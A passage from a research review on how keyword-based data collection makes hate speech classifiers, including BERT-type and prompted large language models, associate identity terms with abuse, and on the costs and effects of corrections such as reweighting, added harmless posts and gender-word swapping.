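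Explicit abuse seems to help explain the gap on Wikipedia. They reject this explanation because about the same share of abusive posts contains a listed word in both samples, but that comparison leaves out the harmless posts. In the random sample, a listed word is 4.3 times as common in abusive posts as in harmless ones, but in the topic sample it is only 2.6 times as common. People discussing immigration or religion use more harsh language without being abusive, so a listed word is weaker evidence of abuse in the topic sample. The lower share of abusive posts in that sample probably reduced the score as well.

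The experiment does not show whether a query biases identity terms. A classifier that had learned to treat "muslim" as a sign of abuse could still score well, because the test posts came from the same subset and would have the same bias. The design also could not have produced the bias described earlier, because a search for a group's name alone has a selection ratio of 1 for that name. The abusive share of posts with "muslim" should therefore be about the same in both samples. A fair test of the query would be to search for insults, or for phrases like "islam terrorism", and then measure whether the abusive share of posts with "muslim" changes.

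### A representative day of Twitter

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide a random sample large enough to compare with the academic datasets. They started from all the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, removed retweets, and drew 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where people mainly tweet in English. Three trained annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets hateful, offensive or neutral, and all three agreed on 93.4% of them. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

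The targets of hate varied widely. Political groups were the target of 66% of the hateful German tweets but none of the Arabic ones. Religion accounted for 41% of the hate in India, mostly against Muslims, and none in Kenya. In eight of the 12 samples, political hate was much more common than in academic datasets. Hate based on gender was also often more common than in those datasets, and hate based on religion was often less common.

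Researchers therefore choose topics in proportions that do not match what people post, and the query explanation requires this mismatch. But Tonneau and colleagues counted how many datasets cover each target. They did not count how often "Muslim" occurs in hateful and harmless posts within those datasets. Researchers can also build a dataset about religious hate with or without keywords.

They also tested publicly available detectors. The score in the table below is average precision, which is high when a model ranks hateful tweets above other tweets. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of hateful tweets, so the last column divides the score by that share. The table includes only the samples for which they state the share, and the ratios in the last column are approximate because of rounding.

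| Sample | Hateful tweets | Best score, academic datasets | Best score, random tweets | Multiple of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.4% | 58.9% | 10.1% | 25 |
| United States | 0.5% | 58.9% | 12.3% | 25 |
| India | 1.7% | 61.9% | 42.9% | 25 |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 65.7% | 30.9% | 100 |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 31.6% | 9.1% | 45 |
| German | 1.0% | 64.3% | 19.3% | 19 |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 90.2% | 11.1% | 37 |

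Scores were much lower on random tweets in every sample. The best detector for each language averaged 23.1% across the five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Some of the drop from the academic datasets occurs because those datasets contain far more hate, which raises even a random ranking's score. The share of hateful tweets also affects comparisons between countries. India's score is more than three times that of the United States, but so is its share of hateful tweets, and both scores are about 25 times what a random ranking would achieve.

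Scores were higher where academic datasets covered targets similar to those in the random tweets, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples. The scores did not correlate significantly with the amount of labelled data. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that covering the right targets matters more than collecting more posts. This is a good hypothesis, but it is not settled, because there were only 12 samples and the scores depend on how common hate is.

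The study's closest evidence on identity terms is its error analysis. Among hateful tweets that the best detectors missed, political hate was over-represented in ten of the twelve samples, while religious hate was under-represented in ten and racial hate in eight. Detectors would produce this pattern if they reacted to words for religions and races, but also if they had learned what religious and racial hate looks like. Telling these explanations apart requires the false positive rate for harmless tweets that mention each group, which the study does not report.

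### The experiment that would isolate the query

A direct test would start with every post from one platform over one period, as *HateDay* did. The researchers would draw one set of these posts at random and retrieve another with a query. Both sets have to come from the same period because, as Wich and colleagues note, posts collected within a few weeks may cover only the topics of those weeks. The researchers would mix the sets before labelling, so that the same annotators judged both without knowing which set each post came from.

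They would then discard posts at random within each class until the sets were equal in size and in their share of abusive posts. This does not bias a naive Bayes weight, which depends only on how common a word is within each class. They would train the same unigram classifier on each set and compare the weights of identity terms chosen in advance. The expected difference for each word is the logarithmic term in the earlier formula for weights.

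If "Muslim" had a weight of 0.4 in the random set and 2.0 in the queried set, the query would have added 1.6. If the weight was 2.0 in both, the query would have added nothing, and the cause would lie in language use, the platform or the annotators. Having a second group of annotators relabel the random set would separate the annotators' effect from the other two. Retraining on many resamples would show how much of the difference is due to chance, and trying several queries would show whether the result holds for other lists of words.

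The obstacle is labelling a large enough random set. At the 0.4% rate that Tonneau and colleagues found in English, collecting 1,000 hateful tweets would require about 250,000 random ones, with three judgments for each. Their English sample contains only about 80 hateful tweets, spread over many targets. A version that needs less labelling would apply a query to a random sample that people have already labelled, and treat the posts it retrieves as the queried set. The Gab posts could serve as this sample because more than 2,000 of them are hateful, but the result would apply only to Gab.

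No published study seems to make this comparison. Besides Razo and Kübler's, the nearest is *NaijaHate* (2024), in which Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues worked with 2.2 billion tweets by users in Nigeria. They built one training set of 1,607 tweets using 89 words associated with hate and 45 names for communities. They built another, of 2,405 tweets, by training a classifier on the first set, labelling some of the tweets it scored as most likely to be hateful, retraining it and repeating the process 25 times. The same four annotators also labelled about 30,000 random tweets.

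The 134 search terms were absent from 93.8% of the hateful tweets in the random sample, compared with 72.5% in the set chosen by the classifier and 7.5% in the keyword set. The query therefore captured a small and unusual part of the hate on Nigerian Twitter. When Tonneau and colleagues cut the two training sets to the same size and class proportions, models trained on the more varied set did significantly better on the random tweets.

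That design holds the platform, annotators, dataset size and proportion of each class constant, so it shows that the method of collection affects performance. However, it compares collection by query with collection by a classifier that itself started from the query, and the researchers did not examine the weights of words such as "Muslim" or "Igbo". They used the random tweets only for testing, and those included only 49 hateful tweets, too few to train a useful classifier for comparison.

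## What pretrained and large language models do with the association

In a linear unigram model, replacing "brother" with "sister" changes the score by the same amount in every sentence. Many newer abuse classifiers don't behave this way, because developers start from a pretrained language model such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa. These models learn to predict missing words in large collections of general text. Developers then continue the training on a smaller labelled dataset, a step called fine-tuning.

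A fine-tuned model converts a whole text x into a list of numbers h(x) and computes

score(x) = b + v · h(x)

Fine-tuning sets the constant b and the weights v, and usually adjusts how the model computes h. If x′ is the same text with a different identity term, the score changes by v · [h(x′) − h(x)]. Because h depends on every word and on their order, that change can be large in one sentence and close to zero in another. Such a model can represent rules that a unigram model cannot, such as that "Muslim" affects the score only near an insult.

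But nothing in a keyword-collected training set favours that rule over one in which the identity term always matters. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a rule that works on the training data but fails elsewhere.

Pretraining can make a classifier less likely to learn the shortcut, because general text includes many ordinary mentions of a group that the query missed. It can also add other associations, which may be why most entries in the emotion competition showed racial bias in the opposite direction from the baseline.

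### How BERT-type classifiers treated identity terms

In 2020, *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* compared BERT with a bag-of-words logistic regression trained on the same random sample of Gab posts. To measure how much BERT relied on a word across contexts, the researchers masked the word and averaged the change in the hate score over many versions of the neighbouring words, which a language model generated. Besides slurs, the 20 words with the highest averages included "jews", "mosques", "islam", "homosexuality", "mexican" and "muslim". They also included "nihon", "niro" and "nitrous", probably because BERT splits rare words into pieces and these words share their first piece with a slur.

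The researchers then ran both classifiers on 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing identity terms, which they assumed to be free of hate speech apart from quotations. The logistic regression flagged 24% of the articles and BERT flagged 22%. BERT's results varied by several points between training runs, so the two did about equally badly. BERT's ability to read context did improve its classification of posts like its training data, with an F1 of 68 on the Gab test posts compared with 60 for the logistic regression, but it didn't noticeably reduce false positives on news.

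The result was different for classifiers trained on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. On 5,000 articles containing a shorter list of identity terms, the logistic regression flagged 33%, while BERT flagged only 8%. So BERT can avoid much of the shortcut when trained on some datasets. Neither dataset came from a keyword search, so these results concern fine-tuning in general.

*HateCheck* (2020), a set of short test cases for hate speech detectors, provides a more direct comparison. BERT fine-tuned on the tweets that Davidson and colleagues had collected with Hatebase correctly classified only 20.6% of neutral statements that mention a group and wrongly flagged the rest. Fine-tuned on Founta and colleagues' mostly random sample, it correctly classified 58.7%.

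The query may explain part of this difference. Almost all of Davidson and colleagues' tweets contain a slur or swear word, so a neutral statement about a group resembles almost nothing in that training set. Founta and colleagues' data include many harmless tweets without such words. But the two datasets also differ in annotators, label definitions and size, so the 38-percentage-point difference can't be attributed to the query alone.

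Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021), in *SS-BERT*, found similar errors after fine-tuning BERT on four datasets: posts from a white supremacist forum, two sets of tweets, and Wikipedia comments. One of the models classified "men and women are segregated in mosques" as toxic. Zhao and colleagues used a program to score how much each comment expressed opinion rather than fact. In all four datasets, among flagged comments with identity terms, the harmless ones had a lower median opinion score than the toxic ones. BERT was flagging some fairly factual sentences that mentioned a group. The comparison covers only flagged comments, so it does not show how often BERT correctly left harmless mentions unflagged.

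### Whether the bias comes from pretraining

These errors could come from the labelled data or from the general text BERT first learned from. Steed, Panda and colleagues (*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, 2022) tried to separate these two sources using RoBERTa and the Wikipedia comments from Dixon and colleagues. Before fine-tuning, they gave RoBERTa sentences of the form "[identity] person is ___" and measured how negative its suggested words were. After fine-tuning, they measured how often the classifier wrongly flagged comments that mentioned each of 50 identity terms.

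Terms with more negative suggestions before fine-tuning tended to have higher false positive rates afterwards, with a correlation of 0.59. But general text and Wikipedia comments can share the same associations, so this correlation would appear even if only the comments mattered. Steed and colleagues therefore used a regression that included both negative sentiment before fine-tuning and the share of a term's mentions in the comments that were toxic. A rise of 0.1 in negative sentiment, about one standard deviation, went with a 3.7% higher false positive rate, and a 10% rise in the toxic share went with a 6.3% higher rate. These two increases are not equivalent, but toxic shares differ between terms by much more than 10%, so the labelled data probably explain more of the variation in false positive rates.

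Adding random noise to the pretrained model's word embeddings before fine-tuning greatly reduced its negative associations, but only modestly reduced the typical bias of the finished classifier. The largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink. A version without pretraining had a similar pattern of bias across terms, but this is weaker evidence because its accuracy was only 67.4%. If the test comments had the same 9.6% toxic share as the full dataset, labelling every comment harmless would have been about 90% accurate.

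One result from Steed and colleagues seems to conflict with this. When they changed how often identity terms appeared in the labelled comments, the pretrained model's bias hardly changed. They explain that deleting comments changes the counts but not the remaining sentences. Part of the result has a simpler explanation. They randomly deleted comments that mentioned a term, which on average leaves the toxic share of the remaining mentions unchanged, so even a unigram model's association between the term and toxicity would have stayed about the same.

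In a test on online biographies, Steed and colleagues equalised the numbers of men's and women's biographies within each occupation. The gender gaps in the classifier's accuracy still followed almost the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.94 between the gaps before and after. A high correlation would also appear if every gap had shrunk by the same proportion, but they report that the gaps stayed relatively stable.

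### A classifier built on language model embeddings

More recent classifiers use much larger pretrained models. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, fine-tuned models that convert a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and added a small neural network that turns those numbers into a probability of hate. The largest model, NV-Embed, has seven billion parameters and is based on the language model Mistral 7B. The researchers trained separate classifiers on four datasets, and most of their error analysis concerns the Implicit Hate Corpus.

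To build that corpus, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021, *Latent Hatred*) chose eight types of US hate group, such as neo-Nazi, anti-Muslim and Black separatist groups, and took the three Twitter accounts with the most followers for each type. From these accounts' 4.7 million tweets, they kept those containing at least one of the 25 words most typical of the account's ideology. They next removed tweets that Davidson and colleagues' 2017 classifier labelled offensive or that contained a word from Hatebase or a list of swear words. Crowdworkers then labelled tweets as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hateful.

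Words used to select tweets for the 2017 dataset were therefore used to exclude tweets from this one. Only 3.2% of the corpus's hateful tweets contain profanity, compared with 69.8% in the 2017 data. A classifier trained on the corpus can't rely on slurs, and group names are among the most informative words left. ElSherief and colleagues found that their BERT models wrongly flagged tweets containing "Jew" and "Black", and they attribute these errors to the many hateful tweets with those words.

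The harmless tweets in the corpus came mostly from the same accounts. An ordinary user's tweet about a Jewish holiday had almost no chance of being included, even if it contained a keyword. The choice of accounts may therefore have mattered more than the keywords. The filter could also have passed on a bias from the earlier 2017 dataset, since a classifier trained on that dataset labels tweets in African American English as offensive far more often than other tweets.

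Cheremetiev and colleagues used 18,666 tweets from the Implicit Hate Corpus, 29% of them implicitly hateful, and left out the explicit hate. On held-out tweets, their NV-Embed classifier wrongly flagged 14% of those labelled harmless, compared with 21% for a BERT-type model pretrained on tweets. The improvement was larger on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements, both toxic and harmless, about 13 minority groups. The NV-Embed classifier trained only on the Implicit Hate Corpus had a macro-averaged F1 of 84.8 on ToxiGen, against 64.5 for the best earlier method. A classifier that flagged every mention of a minority would do badly on ToxiGen, so this one must have used much more than the identity terms.

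The group named in a sentence still affected the classifier's score. The table shows the probability of hate the classifier gave to short sentences about different groups. Cheremetiev and colleagues do not say which dataset they trained it on, although the analysis around these figures concerns the Implicit Hate Corpus.

| Group named | "… are stupid" | "… are superior" | "The state should refuse entry to …" |
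|---|---|---|---|
| They | 0.41 | – | – |
| White people | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Gay | 0.55 | – | – |
| Black people | 0.65 | – | – |
| Muslims | 0.68 | 0.71 | – |
| Jews | 0.69 | – | 0.70 |

A classifier can reasonably give "They are stupid" a low score, because hate speech has to target a protected group and "they" could refer to a football team. The five sentences that name a group are a better test, because each insults people for their race, religion or sexual orientation. Their scores range from 0.53 to 0.69, so the classifier would flag all five with a threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, it would flag the insults to Black people, Muslims and Jews and miss the other two.

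In these scores, the effect of swapping one group name for another depends on the rest of the sentence, which it would not in a unigram classifier. Replacing "White people" with "Muslims" raises the odds of hate by 88% in the sentence with "stupid" but by only 10% in the one with "superior". A plausible reason is that "White people are superior" is a familiar racist claim. An average over many templates could hide such differences, so a template test of a pretrained model should also report results for each kind of sentence.

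These scores are weak evidence because each comes from a single sentence, "Gay are stupid" is ungrammatical, and the list has no harmless sentences such as "Muslims are tall". The classifier's errors on real tweets are more informative. It tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people and to miss hateful ones about the American right. It made both kinds of error on tweets about Islam. ElSherief and colleagues saw a similar pattern with BERT on the same corpus, although Cheremetiev and colleagues do not give false positive rates for each group.

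### Prompted models and a single changed word

Developers can also use a large language model without fine-tuning by describing the task in a prompt. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested four models this way on the *HateCheck* cases in September 2026. Besides the reclaimed slurs discussed earlier, the audit examined 421 templates, 325 of them hateful, that use the same wording for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. A reversal occurs when a model labels at least one version of a hateful template hateful and at least one other harmless.

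| Model | Balanced accuracy, all cases | Hateful templates with a reversal | Extra misses for women, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases. It is a poor measure of consistency between groups, since the model with the lowest balanced accuracy had the fewest reversals. Random errors also cause reversals, so the last column is a better measure of bias. It subtracts a model's average miss rate for the other six groups from its miss rate for women, using the same templates. This excess was clearly above zero for every model except MiniMax.

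The main problem was therefore missed hate against women, whereas identity terms cause false alarms in many fine-tuned classifiers. Hy4 labeled "I really can't stand women like you" harmless, with the explanation that it expressed personal dislike, but labeled the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Its explanations contrasted in this way for 22 of the 30 templates in which it missed the version about women but caught another version. These explanations may not reflect the process that produced the labels.

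The BERT classifiers tested with *HateCheck* had a similar weakness, making errors about twice as often on abuse of women as on abuse of other groups. One explanation for the model trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets is that annotators tended to label sexism as offensive instead of hateful. Nobody can trace the prompted models' errors to a particular set of labels in the same way.

The researchers repeated the test after adding to the prompt a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic. The excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition also includes national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4's explanations included the point that the definition did not list immigrants.

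All four models come from Chinese providers, and the sentences are short, artificial and in English. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, also found that hate speech detection depends on the group targeted. The targeted group and the size of the model affected detection more than instructions to adopt a political persona did.

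None of these tests can show that keyword-collected training data caused the differences. That would require fine-tuning copies of one model on the queried and random samples described earlier, but the audit used each model as its provider supplied it. The provider's choice of pretraining text, training with human feedback and safety rules could each affect how the model treats a sentence about women. The pretraining text might include abuse datasets that researchers collected by keyword and published, or *HateCheck* itself, but an outside tester cannot remove them and retrain the model. The size of a gap also depends on the prompt, since adding the definition more than doubled Hy4's gap for immigrants.

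### When a language model labels the posts

Developers still fine-tune smaller classifiers on old datasets. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025) combines two large collections into about 530,000 labelled tweets, 33% of them hateful, compared with 0.4% in Tonneau and colleagues' random sample of English tweets. Combining datasets can weaken a word's association with hate when that association comes from a single query, as with "football" and sexism. It would have less effect on an association that many of the original queries share.

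A newer option is to have a language model label fresh posts and then train a smaller classifier on those labels. If the team found the posts by keyword, replacing the annotators with a language model changes the miss rate m and the false positive rate f but not the selection ratio, so the query's effect remains.

Suppose a language model labels the posts in the earlier invented example, missing 5% of the abusive posts and wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones, whichever word they contain. It would label 53% of the posts with the identity term and 18% of those with the neutral word as abusive. The annotators labeled 58% and 19% as abusive, and on the platform only 1% of the posts with either word are abusive. More accurate and even-handed labels therefore reduce the gap between the two words from 39 points to 35, and the remaining 35 points come from the query.

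The language model can also add its own bias. For example, it might mistake some attacks on women for personal quarrels. If it missed 12% of the abusive posts with the identity term for this reason, the share of posts with that term labelled abusive would fall to 49%. This would slightly weaken the term's association with abuse, but it would also train the smaller classifier to label some of those attacks as harmless.

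Few studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to combine a keyword search, labels from a language model and a smaller classifier trained on those labels. The closest is *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026), which used language models to label general web texts in several languages. In one experiment, the researchers added about 46,000 texts labelled by Qwen2.5-14B to seven human-labelled datasets and fine-tuned a BERT model on the combination.

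Researchers also tried combining the outputs of four language models. One method counted a text as hateful if at least two of the four models labelled it hateful. Another trained a separate program on the seven human-labelled datasets to combine the models' probabilities. If any of those datasets came from a keyword search, this step could reintroduce its associations. Voting cannot correct errors that all the models share. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, all four models disagreed with the reference label on 26 cases, whereas independent errors would have produced about three. Most of the 26 were insults to individuals or to groups that the benchmark does not count as protected.

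Over 97% of the web texts received the label "neutral", whichever method combined the models. This illustrates a difficulty with having a language model label a random sample instead of collecting posts with a query, because labelling errors do more damage when almost every post is harmless. In the invented example, even with a false positive rate of 2%, two thirds of the identity-term posts that the language model labelled abusive would be harmless. If it wrongly flagged 4% of harmless posts with one group's name and 2% with another's, the smaller classifier could learn that difference even though no query selected the posts.

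Researchers can correct an overall estimate for such errors by having people label a small random sample. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) does this for 17.7 million tweets from trending topics in Germany, which an open-weight language model labelled. In its simplest form, the correction is

corrected share = share labelled by the model + average of (human label − model label) in the checked sample

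Suppose the model labels 30% of all the tweets antagonistic. In the checked sample, it labels 32% antagonistic and people label 25%, a difference of 7 percentage points. Subtracting that difference from 30% gives a corrected share of 23%.

The correction adjusts the total but not the individual labels, so a classifier trained on those labels would still learn the language model's errors. It also doesn't change which tweets were collected. Trending topics select tweets by subject, much as a query does, so the corrected share describes only those tweets. The researchers therefore also analysed more than two million German tweets from Twitter's 1% sample. Comparing the two collections can show how trending topics differ from ordinary traffic, if the human checks are accurate enough in both.

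## Ways to correct the bias and what they cost

Developers can address the bias when they collect posts, assemble the training set, train the classifier or use its scores. Corrections at the collection stage mainly add labelling work. Later corrections take less work, but most can only use posts that the team already has, and many lower the classifier's score on its original test.

### Collecting posts without a keyword list

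Boosted random sampling, as Founta and colleagues used it, keeps ordinary uses of an identity term in the dataset but still relies on a list of offensive words to find most of the abuse. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues replaced the list with existing classifiers, using pooling, a method for building search engine test collections. They trained five kinds of model on each of five earlier hate speech datasets and ran all 25 models on a large random sample of tweets. A tweet entered the pool if any model gave it a hate score above a set threshold, and annotators labelled a random selection from the pool. Labelling only the highest-scoring tweets turned up less varied hate than labelling a random selection did.

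In the final round of 4,999 tweets, 14.1% were hateful. Three workers judged each of the project's 9,667 tweets, and the whole project cost about $5,000, or 52 cents a tweet. At that price, finding one hateful tweet by pooling costs about $3.70. Finding one in a random sample costs about $130 if 0.4% of tweets are hateful, the rate Tonneau and colleagues found in English.

About one in eight of the hateful tweets contained no word from Hatebase or a list of swear words, compared with one in eleven in Founta and colleagues' data. Rahman and colleagues report zero for four keyword-collected datasets, but they assumed this figure rather than counting. The figure is almost certainly wrong for Waseem and Hovy's data, because the query terms included "MKR" and fewer than half of the abusive tweets contained an abusive word.

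Most of the five earlier datasets came from keyword searches, so the 25 models probably had the biases this report describes. Pooling can reverse such a bias, because the models' false alarms become harmless training examples once people have read them. In the earlier invented example, each word has 100 abusive and 9,900 harmless posts. Suppose the models select 80 of the abusive posts for each word but, because of their bias, 20% of the harmless posts with the identity term and only 5% of those with the neutral word. The pool then has 80 abusive and 1,980 harmless posts with the identity term (4% abusive), and 80 abusive and 495 harmless posts with the neutral word (14% abusive). Rahman and colleagues measured hate words, not identity terms, so their results don't show whether this happened.

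Active learning, the cycle of labelling and retraining used in *NaijaHate*, does not need earlier datasets. Starting from five hateful and five harmless tweets, Rahman and colleagues found about 80% of the hateful tweets with half the labelling that pooling had required. But they searched only among tweets that pooling had already selected, one in seven of which was hateful. Starting from ten tweets might work much less well on ordinary Twitter traffic, where hateful tweets are rarer.

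The limit on posts per author that Wiegand and colleagues recommend is easy to apply during collection, but applying it afterwards can remove most of the examples in a class. In Waseem and Hovy's data, a limit of 50 tweets per account would leave fewer than 80 of the roughly 1,930 racist tweets.

### Adding harmless posts

If only a few words are biased, a team can sample more posts that contain them. For Waseem and Hovy's data, Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding random tweets that contain "announcer", "commentator", "football" or "sport", few of which would be sexist. They caution that this would not fully correct the dataset, because other words are biased too.

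The number of extra posts needed can be large. In Warner and Hirschberg's dataset, about 205 of the 256 mentions of "Jew" are in abusive posts, while about 490 of all 3,438 posts are abusive. Counting each mention as one post, a team would have to add about 2,000 harmless posts containing "Jew" to bring the word's abusive share down to that of the whole dataset, which would increase the dataset's size by more than half.

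Dixon and colleagues avoided the cost of labelling by taking passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless. They checked 1,000 passages and found that 99.5% were harmless. For each of the worst-affected terms, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share of texts containing it down to the overall rate. They did this separately for each range of comment lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and their neural network was sensitive to length. They added the same number of random passages to a control version.

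| Training set | FPED | FNED | AUC, held-out comments | AUC, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127,820 comments | 7.4 | 3.7 | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| With 4,620 random passages | 7.8 | 3.7 | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| With 4,620 chosen passages | 5.3 | 3.1 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

FNED is the same sum as FPED, but for false negative rates. Dixon and colleagues report values ten times as large as those given here. Those values are too large for one run, because there are about 50 terms and each adds at most 1. They are probably totals over ten training runs, and Zhang and colleagues also report a tenth of them. If so, the average term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by 15 percentage points before the correction and 11 points after it. The correction barely reduced accuracy, but most of the bias remained.

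Perspective's developers later used the same method. Borkan and colleagues compared its first and sixth versions by measuring how often a toxic sentence without a given term scored higher than a harmless sentence with it. On template sentences, this share rose from 43% to 91% for "homosexual" and from 57% to 84% for "gay". On real comments, most of the improvement was in comments under 100 characters, where the developers had added the most data. Scores did not improve for short comments about Black and Asian people, groups for which the developers had added no data. The two versions may have differed in other ways, but this pattern suggests that added data helps mainly with the terms and lengths it covers.

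Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, built a balanced training set of 200,000 comments from the Civil Comments data. Half of the comments were toxic, and half of the comments in each class mentioned an identity. To get this balance, they repeated some comments, dropped others and used a program to paraphrase sentences they had written. In their best model, a small neural network that used word frequencies, AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.82, while F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.75.

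| Comments | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning an identity | 3% | 11% |
| Not mentioning one | 1% | 6% |

Reichert and colleagues conclude that the bias fell, because the first rate is now less than twice the second, down from three times. But the difference between the rates grew from two percentage points to five, so more people who mention an identity would have a harmless comment flagged. This is probably because the new training set had a higher share of toxic comments than the test set, where only about 8% were toxic.

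Reichert and colleagues also ran the rebalanced network on 1,984 tweets by members of the US House of Representatives that mentioned an identity, which they assumed were all harmless. It flagged 6.9% of them, while Perspective flagged 10.3%. They give no figure for their own network before rebalancing, so the comparison does not show that rebalancing helped. The rebalanced network still flagged a tweet wishing Muslims a peaceful Ramadan, which they explain by saying that their paraphrases did not cover enough of the positive contexts in which people mention a group.

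### Weighting the posts a team already has

Zhang and colleagues propose a correction that needs no new posts. Let x be the full text of a post, z the identity terms in it and y its label. P is the distribution of posts in the dataset, and Q is the distribution in an ideal world where identity terms are independent of the label. If each post counts in proportion to Q(x, y, z)/P(x, y, z), then training on the dataset is equivalent to training on posts from the ideal world. That ratio is a product of three others:

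Q(x, y, z) / P(x, y, z) = [Q(x | y, z) / P(x | y, z)] × [Q(y | z) / P(y | z)] × [Q(z) / P(z)]

Zhang and colleagues assume that a post's chance of entering the dataset depends only on its label and its identity terms. Posts with a given label and term are then a random sample of all such posts, so the first ratio is 1. They also assume that each term is as common in the dataset as in the ideal world, which makes the last ratio 1. Since Q(y | z) equals Q(y) in the ideal world, what remains is

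weight = Q(y) / P(y | z)

Each comment's weight is Q(y), its label's share of the whole dataset, divided by that label's share of the comments with the same identity term. In the Wikipedia dataset, 9.6% of all comments and 57.4% of the 868 comments with "gay" are toxic. A toxic comment with "gay" therefore gets a weight of 0.096/0.574, or 0.17, and a non-toxic one gets 0.904/0.426, or 2.12. With these weights, the 498 toxic comments count as 83 and the 370 non-toxic ones as 785, which brings the toxic share to 9.6%.

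A keyword query violates the first assumption because the only harmless posts it retrieves are those that contain a query term. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address selection by topic.

Weighting can even distort data that were accurate. In the dataset, as on the platform, 55% of posts with both the identity term and a query term are abusive. Weighting lowers this share to 20%, the figure assumed earlier for the whole dataset, including posts with neither the identity term nor the neutral word. A classifier trained on the weighted posts would underestimate abuse in posts with both terms and still have no examples of ordinary mentions of the identity term.

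### Swapping gendered words

To correct gender bias in a dataset, Park and colleagues copied each tweet that contained male or female words, swapped those words, and kept the label. Each sexist tweet about women then has a matching one about men, so the gendered words no longer predict the label. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with weighting on 12,097 of the tweets from searches by Waseem and Hovy and by Waseem alone.

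| Training | AUC, original test | AUC, templates | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.920 | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.204 |
| Swapping | 0.911 | 0.651 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Weighting | 0.897 | 0.686 | 0.057 | 0.086 |

Swapping cut the gap in false positives by 68% and weighting cut it by 61%. Weighting reduced AUC by 0.023 on the original test, compared with 0.004 on the Wikipedia comments and 0.006 on the Civil Comments data. Only the sexism data came from a keyword search, so the violated assumption may explain the larger loss, but this dataset is also by far the smallest. On the Wikipedia comments, weighting lowered the FPED from 7.4 to 4.8, slightly more than Dixon and colleagues' added passages did.

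Swapping assumes that the rest of a sentence is equally likely, and has the same label, whichever gender it mentions. Zhang and colleagues object that it can produce meaningless sentences such as "He gives birth." A more serious problem is that a swapped copy of a misogynous tweet would often have the wrong label, because under the misogyny competition's rules an insult aimed at a male footballer is not misogynous.

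Swapping also becomes harder with more groups. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) generates swapped sentences in three ways, including with a large language model, but still has to handle groups, such as Sikhs, that are irrelevant to hate speech in Dutch society.

### Debiased embeddings and a less biased dataset

Park and colleagues tried two more corrections on the sexism data. In the first, they started from word embeddings that other researchers had altered to remove gender stereotypes. In the second, they trained a network on Founta and colleagues' tweets, then fine-tuned it on the sexism data. The AUC columns show the range across the three networks.

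| Correction | FPED, convolutional | FPED, recurrent | FPED, recurrent with attention | AUC, original test | AUC, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.263 | 0.254 | 0.306 | 0.887–0.906 | 0.631–0.635 |
| Debiased embeddings | 0.337 | 0.270 | 0.330 | 0.882–0.902 | 0.627–0.658 |
| Swapping | 0.104 | 0.040 | 0.098 | 0.879–0.898 | 0.657–0.676 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.240 | 0.181 | 0.212 | 0.874–0.896 | 0.650–0.761 |
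| Swapping and debiased embeddings | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.059 | 0.873–0.895 | 0.647–0.689 |
| Swapping and fine-tuning | 0.122 | 0.095 | 0.065 | 0.862–0.889 | 0.671–0.814 |
| All three | 0.095 | 0.059 | 0.030 | 0.854–0.884 | 0.703–0.912 |

Using debiased embeddings alone widened the false positive gap in every network. This fits the earlier evidence that the bias came from the tweets, since a network can relearn the association from them during training. Swapping, which changes the tweets, had the largest effect of any single correction.

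Park and colleagues single out the recurrent network with swapping and debiased embeddings as the most effective combination, since it reduced the FNED by 98% and the FPED by 89%. The network with attention and all three corrections seems better. Its FPED is nearly the same, at 0.030, but its AUC on the templates is 0.912, compared with 0.667. The corrections lowered its AUC on the original test by 0.035. Some of the gain on the templates probably comes from a change in the definition of abuse, because general insults count as abusive both in the templates and in Founta and colleagues' labels.

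### Why the usual scores can mislead

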